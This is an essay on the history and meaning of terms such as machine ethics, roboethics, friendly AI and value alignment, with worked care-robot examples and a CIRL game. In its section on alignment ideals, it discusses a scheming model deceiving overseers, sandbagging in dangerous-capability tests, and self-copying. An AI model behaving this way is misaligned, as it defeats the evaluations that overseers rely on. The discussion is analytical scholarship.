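A clever program might not need to check every plan, so Stenseke asks how hard the problems themselves are, whatever program or computer someone uses. One of his results concerns a consequentialist machine that has *n* actions available and can use each at most once. Its options are known, and the situation doesn't change while it computes. It can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that takes any plan and, in a single step, returns a number for how good the outcome would be. The only complication is that actions interact,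 so a combination can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. For example, a sedative and a painkiller might each help a patient but kill her if taken together.

Even with this help, a machine that must be certain of finding the best combination has to ask the oracle about every one. Suppose it has asked about all but one. The last could still be better than all the others, and their values give no hint about it, because Stenseke puts no limit on how actions may interact. With *n* actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so each extra action roughly doubles the work. If the order of the actions also matters, as it does with an anaesthetic and an operation, the number grows much faster:

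| Available actions | Combinations, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | About 7.2 × 10³² |

Allen and colleagues had already worried that a machine could never finish weighing all the consequences of an action. Stenseke's result is in one way more discouraging, because his machine is given the consequences and still cannot finish in time.

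However, some of the assumptions make the problem harder than it usually is. Real actions mostly don't interact in arbitrary ways. If their effects added up, the machine could evaluate each action separately and keep all the good ones, which takes ten evaluations for ten actions. Stenseke also requires the very best plan, although many people think that morality requires only a permissible one. He replies to this objection that anyone who accepts less than the best has to say how much less is acceptable. That is fair, but designers can often set that limit for a particular machine. He also notes that consequentialists such as Bentham and Mill offered their principle as a standard for judging actions and did not insist that anyone calculate with it before acting.

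Without an oracle, the machine has to predict the consequences itself. Stenseke illustrates this with a version of the runaway trolley in which a public holiday affects how many operators are at work, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and stress affects whether a trolley runs away. A Bayesian network represents such dependencies as a diagram whose links show which factors directly affect which others. Each factor has probabilities that depend on the factors affecting it. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. Roughly, NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Simple networks, such as a single chain of causes, are easy to compute, but a designer who simplifies the network to save time may leave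 out a cause that matters.

The hardest cases that Stenseke discusses involve a machine that sees only part of its surroundings and must choose a whole course of action. Finding the best course over a limited period is possible in principle but generally intractable. If there is no limit on how far ahead the machine must look, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program could solve every case, however long it ran. A consequentialist who counts all future effects equally should probably worry more about this undecidability than one who cares mainly about the next few hours.

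Stenseke finds similar difficulties for machines that follow rules and for machines that learn virtues, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best answer, in any situation the machine might meet. It is no reason to give up on imperfect ones. The Andersons' reminder robot chooses among a few actions using three duties, so it never gets near these limits. (It pays for this in flexibility, since it can't consider an option that its makers left out.)

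Stenseke's work is highly computational and concerns tractability, one of the questions that Segun assigns to computational ethics. But Stenseke presents it as a contribution to machine ethics, and "computational ethics" isn't among his keywords.

### Modelling human moral judgement

Awad and colleagues took the name from the neuroscientist David Marr's "computational vision". Marr described seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, and wanted a description precise enough to program into a machine. His approach helped engineers build machines that recognise objects and helped psychologists understand human sight. Awad and colleagues hope that a similar approach to ethics will have both benefits.

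Researchers in computational ethics want to express both normative and descriptive ethics as algorithms. Normative ethics concerns what is right, while descriptive ethics concerns what people think is right and how they reach that view. One descriptive model covers how people judge an action that no rule addresses. It estimates how many people would want to do the same thing and what would happen if they all did, then converts the result into a degree of moral acceptability. The model could explain why people disapprove of picking a single flower in a park, which harms nobody by itself but would leave the flower bed bare if 500 visitors wanted a flower and each took one.

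In their glossary, Awad and colleagues define machine ethics as the study of how to design and implement ethical decision-making in machines. So for them machine ethics is the practical work, and computational ethics is a larger project that connects it with the study of human morality. Segun instead uses "machine ethics" for the theory and "computational ethics" for the practice. A researcher who writes an ethical decision-making program for a care robot is doing machine ethics according to Awad and colleagues, but computational ethics according to Segun.

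The framework relies on reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Someone who uses it compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises either when they conflict, until the two are consistent. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as logic, formulas or code. They measure the judgements statistically, using representative samples of experts and the public.

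Awad and colleagues show how this might work for kidney exchanges, which match donors with compatible patients. One obvious principle is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but that often leaves ties. For example, two sets of matches might each save three patients and differ only in whether the third kidney goes to patient C or patient D. Researchers could ask the public which features of a patient should count, then ask people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients and calculate each feature's weight from their answers. The matching program would use these weights to break ties.

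Suppose the resulting program favours patients in good general health, so the kidney goes to C. Someone checks the results and finds that this reasonable-looking rule makes poorer patients lose most of the ties, because poverty has given them other illnesses. The researchers then have to change the program, or the principle behind it, and test it again.

People can also learn about their own moral judgments from machines. When a new disease fills intensive-care wards, doctors may ration beds partly by criteria that appear in no official policy and that they may not have noticed themselves. A program trained on their past decisions could reveal these criteria. People would still have to decide whether each criterion was sound or a prejudice.

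The framework is weakest when principles and judgements conflict. In 2016, Germany set up a commission on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, which ruled that a car must not use people's ages to decide whom to save. Research on public opinion found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. Reflective equilibrium requires the two to agree, but it doesn't specify whether to drop the ban or persuade the public to accept it. Awad and colleagues suggest several ways forward, such as asking what the public would think if it were better informed, but they acknowledge that the practical steps for reaching equilibrium "remain to be determined".

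Richter raises a similar problem about a program by Limarga and colleagues that can revise its moral conclusions. The program changes its recommendation when it receives information about a relevant duty, but only because its makers had decided in advance that duties outweigh good consequences. It can't evaluate that decision, just as the kidney program can apply its weights but can't evaluate them.

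*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a later attempt to fill in the missing steps, using several language models. Over 20 steps, the system records where an intuition conflicts with a principle, the alternatives, the reasons for each and how it reached its final judgement. This also doesn't settle whether the intuition or the principle should give way, but a person can at least inspect the reasons and reject them.

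## Roboethics and robot ethics

"Roboethics" first meant the ethics of the people who make and use robots. Within a few years, writers were also using the word for the ethics that engineers might put into the robots.

### Sanremo and the roadmap

Gianmarco Veruggio, who heads a school of robotics in Genoa, wrote in the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) that he had coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and officially proposed it at a symposium in Sanremo in early 2004. In Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010), an interview, he said that the word "did not exist before" the symposium and that even Google had no trace of it. The two accounts are consistent if he kept the word mostly to himself for two years. The 2002 date rests on his own recollection, so 2004 is the safer date for the first public use. A review by Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011), citing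 Veruggio, instead dates the beginning of roboethics to the roadmap and to a declaration that participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka signed in February 2004, after the symposium.

Veruggio's school organised the symposium with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and invited philosophers, lawyers and sociologists as well as roboticists. In *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005), Veruggio reports that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes in two days of debate. Some roboticists considered their work purely technical and felt no social responsibility for it. Others had short-term concerns, for instance that robots should follow social conventions and treat people with respect. A third group worried about long-term effects, such as a widening gap between rich and poor countries. The second group's concerns were partly about how robots should behave,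 although the symposium launched "roboethics" as a name for the ethics of humans.

EURON, a European network for robotics research, then funded a workshop to write a roadmap for the new field. Veruggio had announced it for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa in February and March 2006. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed. They looked about ten years ahead and left out robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. Veruggio said the target was the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, "not the robot and its artificial ethics".

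The roadmap covers eight areas of robotics: humanoids, factory robots, household servants, networked robots, outdoor robots, health care, the military, and education and entertainment. For each, it lists benefits, problems and recommendations. For factory robots, one problem is lost jobs and one recommendation is retraining. The problems with humanoids include children becoming attached to them and criminals taking control of them. The contributors recommended that humanoids carry serial numbers, as cars do, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. They also recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they can't guarantee that it will behave correctly.

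### Why roboticists wanted their own ethics

Veruggio argued mainly from the history of other sciences. Nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had confronted the ethics of their work only after alarming events, when the public in many countries was already demanding that the work stop or come under strict control. Robotics had not yet had such a scandal, and he wanted roboticists to think about ethics before it did. In *Model behaviour*, a trade magazine article, he described this as developing an applied ethics "in real-time", alongside the technology.

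The argument is partly about self-protection, since outsiders are less likely to shut down a profession that deals with its own ethical problems early. This helps explain why Veruggio aimed roboethics at people, because a professional ethics has to guide someone who can read it, argue about it and be fired for ignoring it. He also liked the name because it recalls bioethics, which deals with what doctors and biologists may do.

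The need for a separate ethics of robotics is less obvious. In *Roboethics*, the editorial of a special issue on the subject, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos asked whether the general principles of ethics might be enough. They answered that robots coming onto the market would raise new issues requiring new cultural and legal tools. The roadmap supports them only in part. Its principles include informed consent, privacy and human dignity, all familiar from medicine, and it takes a four-part code on privacy, accuracy, property and access from computer ethics. The newer element seems to be a machine that learns from experience and moves around among people, so that even its designers can't always predict what it will do to those people.

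### Whose ethics?

Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, traces the confusion to grammar. "The fear of dogs" can mean people's fear of dogs or the fear that dogs feel. Likewise, "the ethics of robots" can mean thinking ethically about robots or trying to make robots think ethically. Capurro finds that writers sometimes confuse the two meanings, especially when they discuss "moral machines". He considers the questions about people and robots less ambitious in theory than those about making robots think ethically, but more important in practice.

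In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), Peter Asaro distinguishes three meanings of robot ethics: the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. In the body of the article he widens the third meaning to include how robots should treat people, which makes it overlap with the first.

Veruggio later also distinguished three senses of "robot ethics", but divided them differently. The first, for which he reserved the name "roboethics", is the applied ethics of robots' effects on society. The second is the moral code that programmers put into a robot, which the robot follows without being aware of it. The third is the ethics a robot would have of its own if it could consciously reason about its choices and freely adopt a morality. Such a robot would be responsible for its acts instead of its makers.

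Suppose a care home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed, brings them drinks and chats with them. The two schemes sort the questions about it as follows:

| Question about the care robot | Asaro's sense | Veruggio's later sense |
|---|---|---|
| Should it lift a resident who says no, if her daughter tells it to? | Ethics built into robots | The code programmed into the robot |
| Could it reject its code and deserve blame for what it did instead? | Ethics built into robots | The robot's own ethics |
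| May the home dismiss its night nurse because it has the robot? | Ethics of designers and users | Roboethics |
| May a bored visitor kick it? | How people treat robots | Roboethics, if anywhere |

Asaro and Veruggio each list three senses, but only the first and third rows match fairly well. Asaro divides human conduct into two senses and treats the robot's conduct as one, while Veruggio does the reverse. A writer who refers to "the three meanings of robot ethics" therefore has to specify whether they are Asaro's or Veruggio's.

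Asaro thought his three meanings were aspects of one problem, how to distribute responsibility among people and machines that act together, so he did not want a separate field for each. For example, the care robot might drop a resident after the manufacturer fitted a cheap grip sensor, the home skipped an inspection, and a nurse overrode the weight limit on a robot programmed to lift whenever anyone asked. Someone who studies only the program or only the staff will blame whichever they studied. Asaro borrows Bruno Latour's reply to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do", which is that people with guns kill people.

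He recommends starting from the law, because courts already divide responsibility in complicated cases and hold companies liable for what their products do. People can use the law without first settling which moral theory is right. He also warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, since people, such as those running a care home, could then escape blame for what they do through robots.

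Asaro holds that moral agency comes in degrees. If two residents call at once and the robot picks one at random, its choice matters morally even though it does no moral reasoning. If it compares how badly each needs help, Asaro would credit it with moral intelligence. If it also learns from its past choices, he would credit it with "dynamic moral intelligence", but he would still not call it a full moral agent. Veruggio's scheme puts all three versions of the robot under the programmed code, or at least has no obvious way to separate them.

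### One word, opposite definitions

Reference works disagree about whether roboethics covers the robot's own conduct. In an older version of Wikipedia's article *Machine Ethics*, machine ethics concerns the moral behaviour of machines, and roboethics concerns that of humans "as they design, construct, use and treat such beings". Elsewhere, Wikipedia treats roboethics as another name for robot ethics, which includes how to design robots that act ethically, and calls that part machine ethics. The care robot's rule about lifting therefore falls outside roboethics under the first definition and inside it under the second. The second account also gives a narrower definition, in which roboethics is only about how people behave towards robots, and later adds that the ethical behaviour of robots is not, strictly speaking, part of roboethics.

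Specialists disagree about these terms, as Wikipedia's volunteers do. *Elementi di Roboetica* divides roboethics into two levels, an applied ethics of robotics and a second level called robot ethics. *Outreach initiative*, from the Barcelona robotics institute IRI, describes three lines of research within roboethics and calls only the one on human action "Roboethics in the strict sense".

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set up a technical committee on roboethics in 2004. The committee, now called Robot Ethics, covers the ethical implications and consequences of robotic technology, according to IEEE RAS's *Robot Ethics*. This is close to what Veruggio meant by "roboethics". But in 2007 Moor defended "robot ethics" as a field of research, arguing that robots might one day be good ethical decision-makers. Research on how to build such robots would be central to the field Moor described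 but marginal to the committee's scope.

Veruggio's own early texts were inconsistent too. In the roadmap of July 2006, he asks whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or of robotic scientists, and answers clearly that the roadmap's target is human ethics. But in the same list of questions he mentions "the need to implement Roboethics in robots", which makes sense only if roboethics is something a robot can have. In *Roboethics*, a journal article published that December, Veruggio and Operto (2006) repeat much of the roadmap but refer to implementing "an ethics" in robots and drop the question about whose ethics roboethics is, perhaps because someone had noticed the problem.

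The ethics of designers is hard to separate from the ethics built into robots because designing a robot involves both. When an engineer programs a care robot never to lift a resident who refuses, she makes an ethical choice and also determines what the robot does. As long as the robot only carries out such rules, asking how it should act is much the same as asking which rules she should write. The two questions differ when the robot learns, because an engineer may choose the training method responsibly and still produce a robot that bullies residents into getting up. Some questions about the engineer's conduct also cannot be settled by any rule for the robot, such as whether she tested it properly or should have refused the job.

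Editors face the same difficulty. The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* has eleven papers in its part on robot ethics and eight in its part on machine ethics. Four of the eleven are about robots that look after patients or children, which makes sense if robot ethics is about the use of robots. But the same part includes a paper on moral competence in social robots, while a paper on engineering "ethically correct robots" is in the part on machine ethics. Judging by their titles, those two papers could easily have gone in the same part.

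### What a body adds

Capurro describes robots as artificial agents that are "mostly" physical devices. He reports that ETHICBOTS, a European project that ran from 2005 to 2008, covered robots, bionic implants and "softbots", which are software-only agents. Moor also stretches the word "robot" to include software. In ordinary use, however, a robot has a body, so a reader who sees "robot ethics" will probably not expect a paper about a program that approves loans.

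The most important difference a body makes is that a robot can physically harm someone directly. A resident who gets bad advice from a screen can ignore it or ask a nurse, but if a robot holding her up lets go, she falls. Software can hurt people too, for example by miscalculating a dose, but usually someone or something else has to act on its output first, which gives people a chance to catch the mistake.

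People probably also become more attached to machines that have bodies, although they grow fond of chatbots too. The roadmap warns about children who confuse the artificial with the real, and it calls for someone to monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes.

Many of the roadmap's other concerns apply equally to software. Its recommendations for humanoids cover safety, security, traceability, identifiability and privacy. Nearly all of them would suit an agent that exists only on a server if an activity log replaced the black box and an account name replaced the serial number. In 2006 the roadmap already predicted that the home robot would become a single system spread over many devices, able to perceive everything in the house, rather than a machine with a distinct body.

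Language models further complicate the use of this label. An agent built on a language model might book a resident's medical appointments and answer her letters without physically handling anything, so the usual sense of "robot ethics" excludes it. If engineers connect a similar model to a robot's cameras and arms, "robot ethics" applies, although the part that makes the decisions may hardly have changed.

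Suppose the resident asks whether she can stand without help, and the model's output is a mistaken yes. A tablet would give her that answer, while the care robot would release her arm. The mistake is the same in both cases, and someone could study it without a robot by testing the model on many such questions. But a fall caused by the robot letting go depends on its body, as do some of the remedies, such as a sensor that stops it from letting go while it is carrying her weight, whatever the model's output.

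"Robot ethics" still suits research on the second kind of problem, including who is responsible for the fall. It is a poor name for research on the model's judgement, because it suggests that the findings apply only to machines with bodies. A study that tests a robot's model only with typed questions also leaves out most of what distinguishes a robot from a model alone.

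## Friendly AI and value alignment

The labels "friendly AI" and "value alignment" apply to machines with or without bodies. The people who introduced these labels were thinking mostly about future systems far more capable than humans, which might be impossible to correct once they were running.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

In September 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist working outside universities, interrupted work on a long paper to write a short one called "Friendly AI". It had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the long paper by April, when his mailing-list post *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) announced a first version. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the full text in June.

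That text, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), defines friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour and does not require engineers to copy the human instinct for friendship or use any other particular design. But Yudkowsky ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since those would fail as the AI improved. The Andersons' reminder robot would not qualify, because it is safe largely because it has so few options.

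Yudkowsky hoped to avoid choosing a moral theory for the machine. He imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. The example works because the parties disagree only about a fact, and Yudkowsky admits that he can't think of any interesting real issue that people have argued entirely on factual grounds. For harder cases, he wanted a machine that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. An Alignment Forum summary titled *Creating Friendly AI* describes his book as being about the design of goal systems, not the content of the goals.

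Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes a reader who recalls that the term "friendly AI" confused people because its meaning was fairly different from the ordinary meaning of the words. By 2014, MIRI wanted to replace the term.

It is uncertain who coined the term "alignment". *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a forum post, traces "AI alignment" to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion, someone from MIRI recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute that year, before anyone used it publicly as a name for the problem. Another participant asked Russell, who said that he had not coined it. The date is clearer, since MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October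 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November.

MIRI deliberately left out the word "value" because, according to the same recollection, it didn't want people to mistake teaching a machine what to value for the whole problem. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda on 23 December. In that agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Of their six research topics, only value learning is about what the goals should be.

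Their examples also have little to do with ethics, since neither needs a moral theory to explain what the system was supposed to do. In one, an evolutionary program was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. In the other, the problem is how to score a system by the amount of diamond in its surroundings when the goal describes diamond as an arrangement of atoms but the system may model the world in some other way.

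*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, dates the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Yudkowsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and others used it. According to the forum post on the term's history, Christiano still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem, but he later renamed his blog "AI Alignment". The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. So "value alignment" and "AI alignment" have differed in scope from early on, although many writers now use them interchangeably. A comment in *Don't call it AI alignment*, another forum discussion, calls "AI alignment" a good but imperfect term, partly because it conflicts with Russell's.

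### A reward that only the human knows

Russell's version of the problem led to a change in how programs are given a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. If the designer leaves out something important, the program isn't trained to take it into account. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward would explain it.

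Copying a person's reward isn't enough, though. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted her reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. It should want *her* to have coffee. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered a formal definition of the value alignment problem that builds this in. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

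- a set of states *s* that the world can be in, and probabilities for how it moves from one state to the next, given the human's action *h* and the robot's action *r*;
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human cares about;
- a reward R(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ), which both players receive;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

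The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values and has to learn the rest from what the human does. Together they try to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward after t steps. Because they share this reward, the robot gains nothing by pursuing an aim of its own and has a reason to find out what θ is.

Suppose a robot in a care home is clearing a resident's table and finds a pile of old letters. Either she wants to keep the letters or she wants them gone, and these are the two possible values of θ. The robot starts with a 70% probability that she wants to keep them. The rewards below are invented, and asking her reduces the reward by 2 points because it interrupts her.

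| Robot's action | She wants to keep them | She wants them gone | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the letters | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Throw them away | −40 | 10 | −25 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Asking is the best choice, even though filing the letters would probably be right. With these numbers, the robot files without asking only if the probability that she wants to keep the letters is above 80%, and throws them away without asking only if it is below 4%. The asymmetry comes from the −40. A robot with the fixed objective "clear the table" would never ask, because it would have nothing to learn.

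The human can also help by choosing her own actions with the robot in mind. Suppose she clears one item herself before the robot begins. Throwing out a newspaper is worth 2 points whatever she thinks of the letters. Throwing out one letter is worth 1 point if she wants them gone. If she were alone, she would start with the newspaper either way, and the robot would learn nothing and have to ask. But the two of them could do better if she started with a letter whenever she wanted the letters gone, and the robot understood why:

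| | She wants to keep them | She wants them gone |
|---|---|---|
| She always starts with the newspaper, and the robot asks | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| She starts with a letter only if she wants them gone, and the robot acts on the hint | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game does not play optimally if she acts as she would alone, which is how ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" in the name to the human's incentive to behave informatively.

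Hints are riskier than questions. If the resident accidentally drops a letter in the bin, a robot that expects her to be teaching it will throw away the rest, which loses 40 points. The players gain the extra point or two only if each is right about how the other is playing, which seems unlikely when the resident is tired and has never heard of the game.

Finding the best strategy is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker who can't see everything, in this case what the human wants. Stenseke found problems of this kind generally intractable. The decision-maker has to choose a rule for what the human would do under every possible θ. There are only four such rules with two values of θ and two actions, but 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, with ten values and five actions. A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper thought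 the method practical for small problems (NIPS, 2016). *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the work by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. It also dropped the assumption that she is fully rational. In the paper's larger problems, the human taught and the robot treated her actions as teaching, much as in the example.

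Developers of large language models mostly trained their models on people's ratings of outputs instead of using the game defined by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But the game illustrates how the starting point changed with the new label, "value alignment". A machine ethicist such as Susan Leigh Anderson begins with duties and asks how a machine can weigh them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a person whose wishes the machine doesn't know, and their definition doesn't mention duties.

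### Three things called alignment

The meaning of "AI alignment" broadened as more researchers took up the term. For any use of it, Jha and colleagues ask what someone is trying to align, and with what. They find three main answers, which they call ideals.

| Ideal | What researchers align | With what | An AI system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure locally | The developers' intentions | its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible |
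| Social judiciousness | Systems in realistic use | Some outside moral or social standard | it creates, perpetuates or worsens bad trends in society |
| Takeover avoidance | What very capable future systems optimise for | Targets that don't involve a takeover | it optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, belongs in the first row. It describes models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users. MIRI's agenda belongs in the last row. A system can satisfy one ideal and fail another. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, is reliable at its task but socially injudicious if it makes people addicted or divides them into hostile groups.

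Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that the ideals compete, so the same research can serve one and hinder another. Their main example is work on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Someone worried about misinformation will want fewer of them, but someone worried about takeover may object because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more capable. It may also have a better grasp of its own situation, including whether anyone is testing it. If such a model had harmful goals, it would be better able to deceive its overseers or to underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. On this view, reducing hallucinations could be a step backwards unless specific countermeasures accompany it.

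Jha and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure the effect, and they list its size as a question for future research. The size probably depends on the method used to reduce hallucinations. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often would reduce false statements without teaching it much about the world, though it would have to become better at judging its own knowledge. Giving it more accurate information about AI laboratories and their tests seems more useful to a scheming model. The example supports little more than caution about counting every reduction in hallucinations as progress on alignment in general.

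Giving a system properties that people want (positive alignment) can also conflict with keeping out properties they don't want (negative alignment). Developers can check fairly easily whether a model has become better at mathematics, but nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test about people. In Jha and colleagues' terms, a model that gets better at mathematics but hallucinates more has improved in positive alignment and worsened in negative alignment.

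They concede that the two are logically equivalent and differ only in what researchers check, but the difference seems larger than that. They formalise positive alignment as "everything the system does is something we want", which does mean the same as "it does nothing we don't want". A machine that never does anything would meet this definition. But most people who ask for a helpful system mean that it should do the things they want, which an idle machine does not.

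One of the three objections they answer is that the disagreements are purely about values, or that some broader concept of alignment covers all three ideals. They reply that if a measure helps one ideal and damages another, no single ideal can unite them. This doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and damage the kidneys, and "health" still covers both organs. But a doctor can't justify prescribing the drug as "good for health" without saying which organ it helps. They need only this weaker point to support their practical advice.

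They also reply that the disagreement can't be purely about values because almost nobody wants an AI takeover. Researchers who give the risk low priority must therefore think it implausible, which is a belief about facts. That is surely true of many, but a researcher could also think a takeover fairly likely and doubt that current work can prevent it, or feel a stronger duty to people whom biased software is harming now.

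Another objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves all three, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they point out that even evaluations vary so much that a regulator worried about demographic bias might end up commissioning a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Finally, someone might ask for data, such as surveys or citation counts. Jha and colleagues reply that researchers need to separate the concepts before they can count anything. That is a good defence of the claim that "alignment" has several meanings, but only evidence can settle how often the ideals compete.

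Their recommendations mostly follow from the two questions of what someone is aligning and with what. Authors should answer both explicitly, and conferences should sort alignment papers and their reviewers by area. Researchers should also use narrower terms for what they actually test. Someone who fears a takeover by future systems can experiment only on present ones, so she might report a result about "preference alignment" and let readers judge how much it bears on takeover. Those who study social harms should say whether a harm comes from biased training data or from misuse of the system, because the remedies differ.

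They also want researchers to acknowledge that their methods differ. Predicting how a chatbot will affect society is speculative, though less so than predicting an AI takeover, which critics often dismiss as speculation. Researchers should also distinguish policy goals from properties of models, because people who share a goal can disagree about what to build. For example, two people might both want to prevent humans from gradually losing influence to AI. One would train models to contradict users who are wrong, so that nobody loses touch with reality, while the other would object that this gives developers too much power over what people believe.

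The last recommendation is to explain these differences to policymakers. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but its auditing provisions don't distinguish between the ideals, so they don't help an official who has to order an alignment audit choose between a test for bias and a test for autonomous self-copying.

### Is value alignment machine ethics renamed?

Value alignment and machine ethics have separate origins. Yudkowsky and the Andersons started from different worries, and their successors still form largely separate communities. But the subjects may have converged, and some authors treat them as one. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) uses "value alignment" as the broad term for attempts to imitate moral intelligence in machines. It discusses the Andersons' learning program as an example, although the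 Andersons called their work machine ethics.

The fields can be usefully compared through a distinction the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew in 2020 between the technical and normative parts of the alignment problem. The technical part is how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to encode. Gabriel didn't think researchers could settle the technical part first and leave the rest to philosophers, because a method may suit some moral theories better than others. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz gives the example of a designer who, by attaching numerical rewards to outcomes, has already leaned towards consequentialism.

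Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses almost only the technical question, because it takes the human's reward as given. Suppose the letters on the table belong to the resident's neighbour, and the resident wants them gone out of spite. If the robot asks her what she wants and then throws the letters away as she tells it to, it has solved its alignment problem perfectly but has helped her do something wrong.

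Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a double meaning in the word "values". It can mean what people in fact want or it can mean ethical principles, and a machine can learn only the first by observation. Concluding that something is right because people do it or approve of it derives an "ought" from an "is", an error that philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians did much better, but only because its makers had made the ethical judgment themselves when they picked well-behaved pedestrians for it to watch. It might have learned to jostle if they had trained it on a crowded New York street.

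A researcher in value alignment could reply that she wants to stop the machine from pursuing things that nobody wants, and never claimed to be teaching it ethics. For her purpose, observation is a sensible way to find out what people want. Kim and colleagues partly allow for this, since they see no fallacy in a system that merely summarises preferences, but they object once someone calls the result moral. They suggest using ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to establish whether it meets them. For instance, a principle of respect for autonomy might forbid the robot to interfere with someone's plans without that person's consent, and the robot would have to observe what the neighbour plans to do with his letters.

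Researchers in both machine ethics and value alignment work on Gabriel's technical and normative questions. In machine ethics, the Andersons' learning program is technical work. In alignment, Soares and Fallenstein wanted "beneficial" goals, which nobody can specify without taking a view on what benefits people. But machine ethicists have usually spent more time on the normative question, and alignment researchers on the technical one.

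Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks the difference in emphasis matters a great deal. He has argued that machine ethics is the wrong approach because people disagree about ethics, so no moral code could satisfy everyone. He also argues that a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, which would be intolerable in something very powerful. He would rather have machines that are safe and obey the law, and would confine dangerous ones.

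He is right that human performance is too low a standard for a very powerful system. For such a system, a limit that engineers can verify may be more useful than a moral theory that they can't. But replacing "ethical" with "safe" doesn't remove the disagreement. Someone still has to decide which harms count, whose harms count and how much risk is acceptable. When the reminder robot reports a patient's refusal to her doctor, it protects her health but limits her autonomy, and people who disagree about ethics will disagree about whether that is safe. Laws don't fully settle the disagreement, because they differ between countries and leave many choices open.

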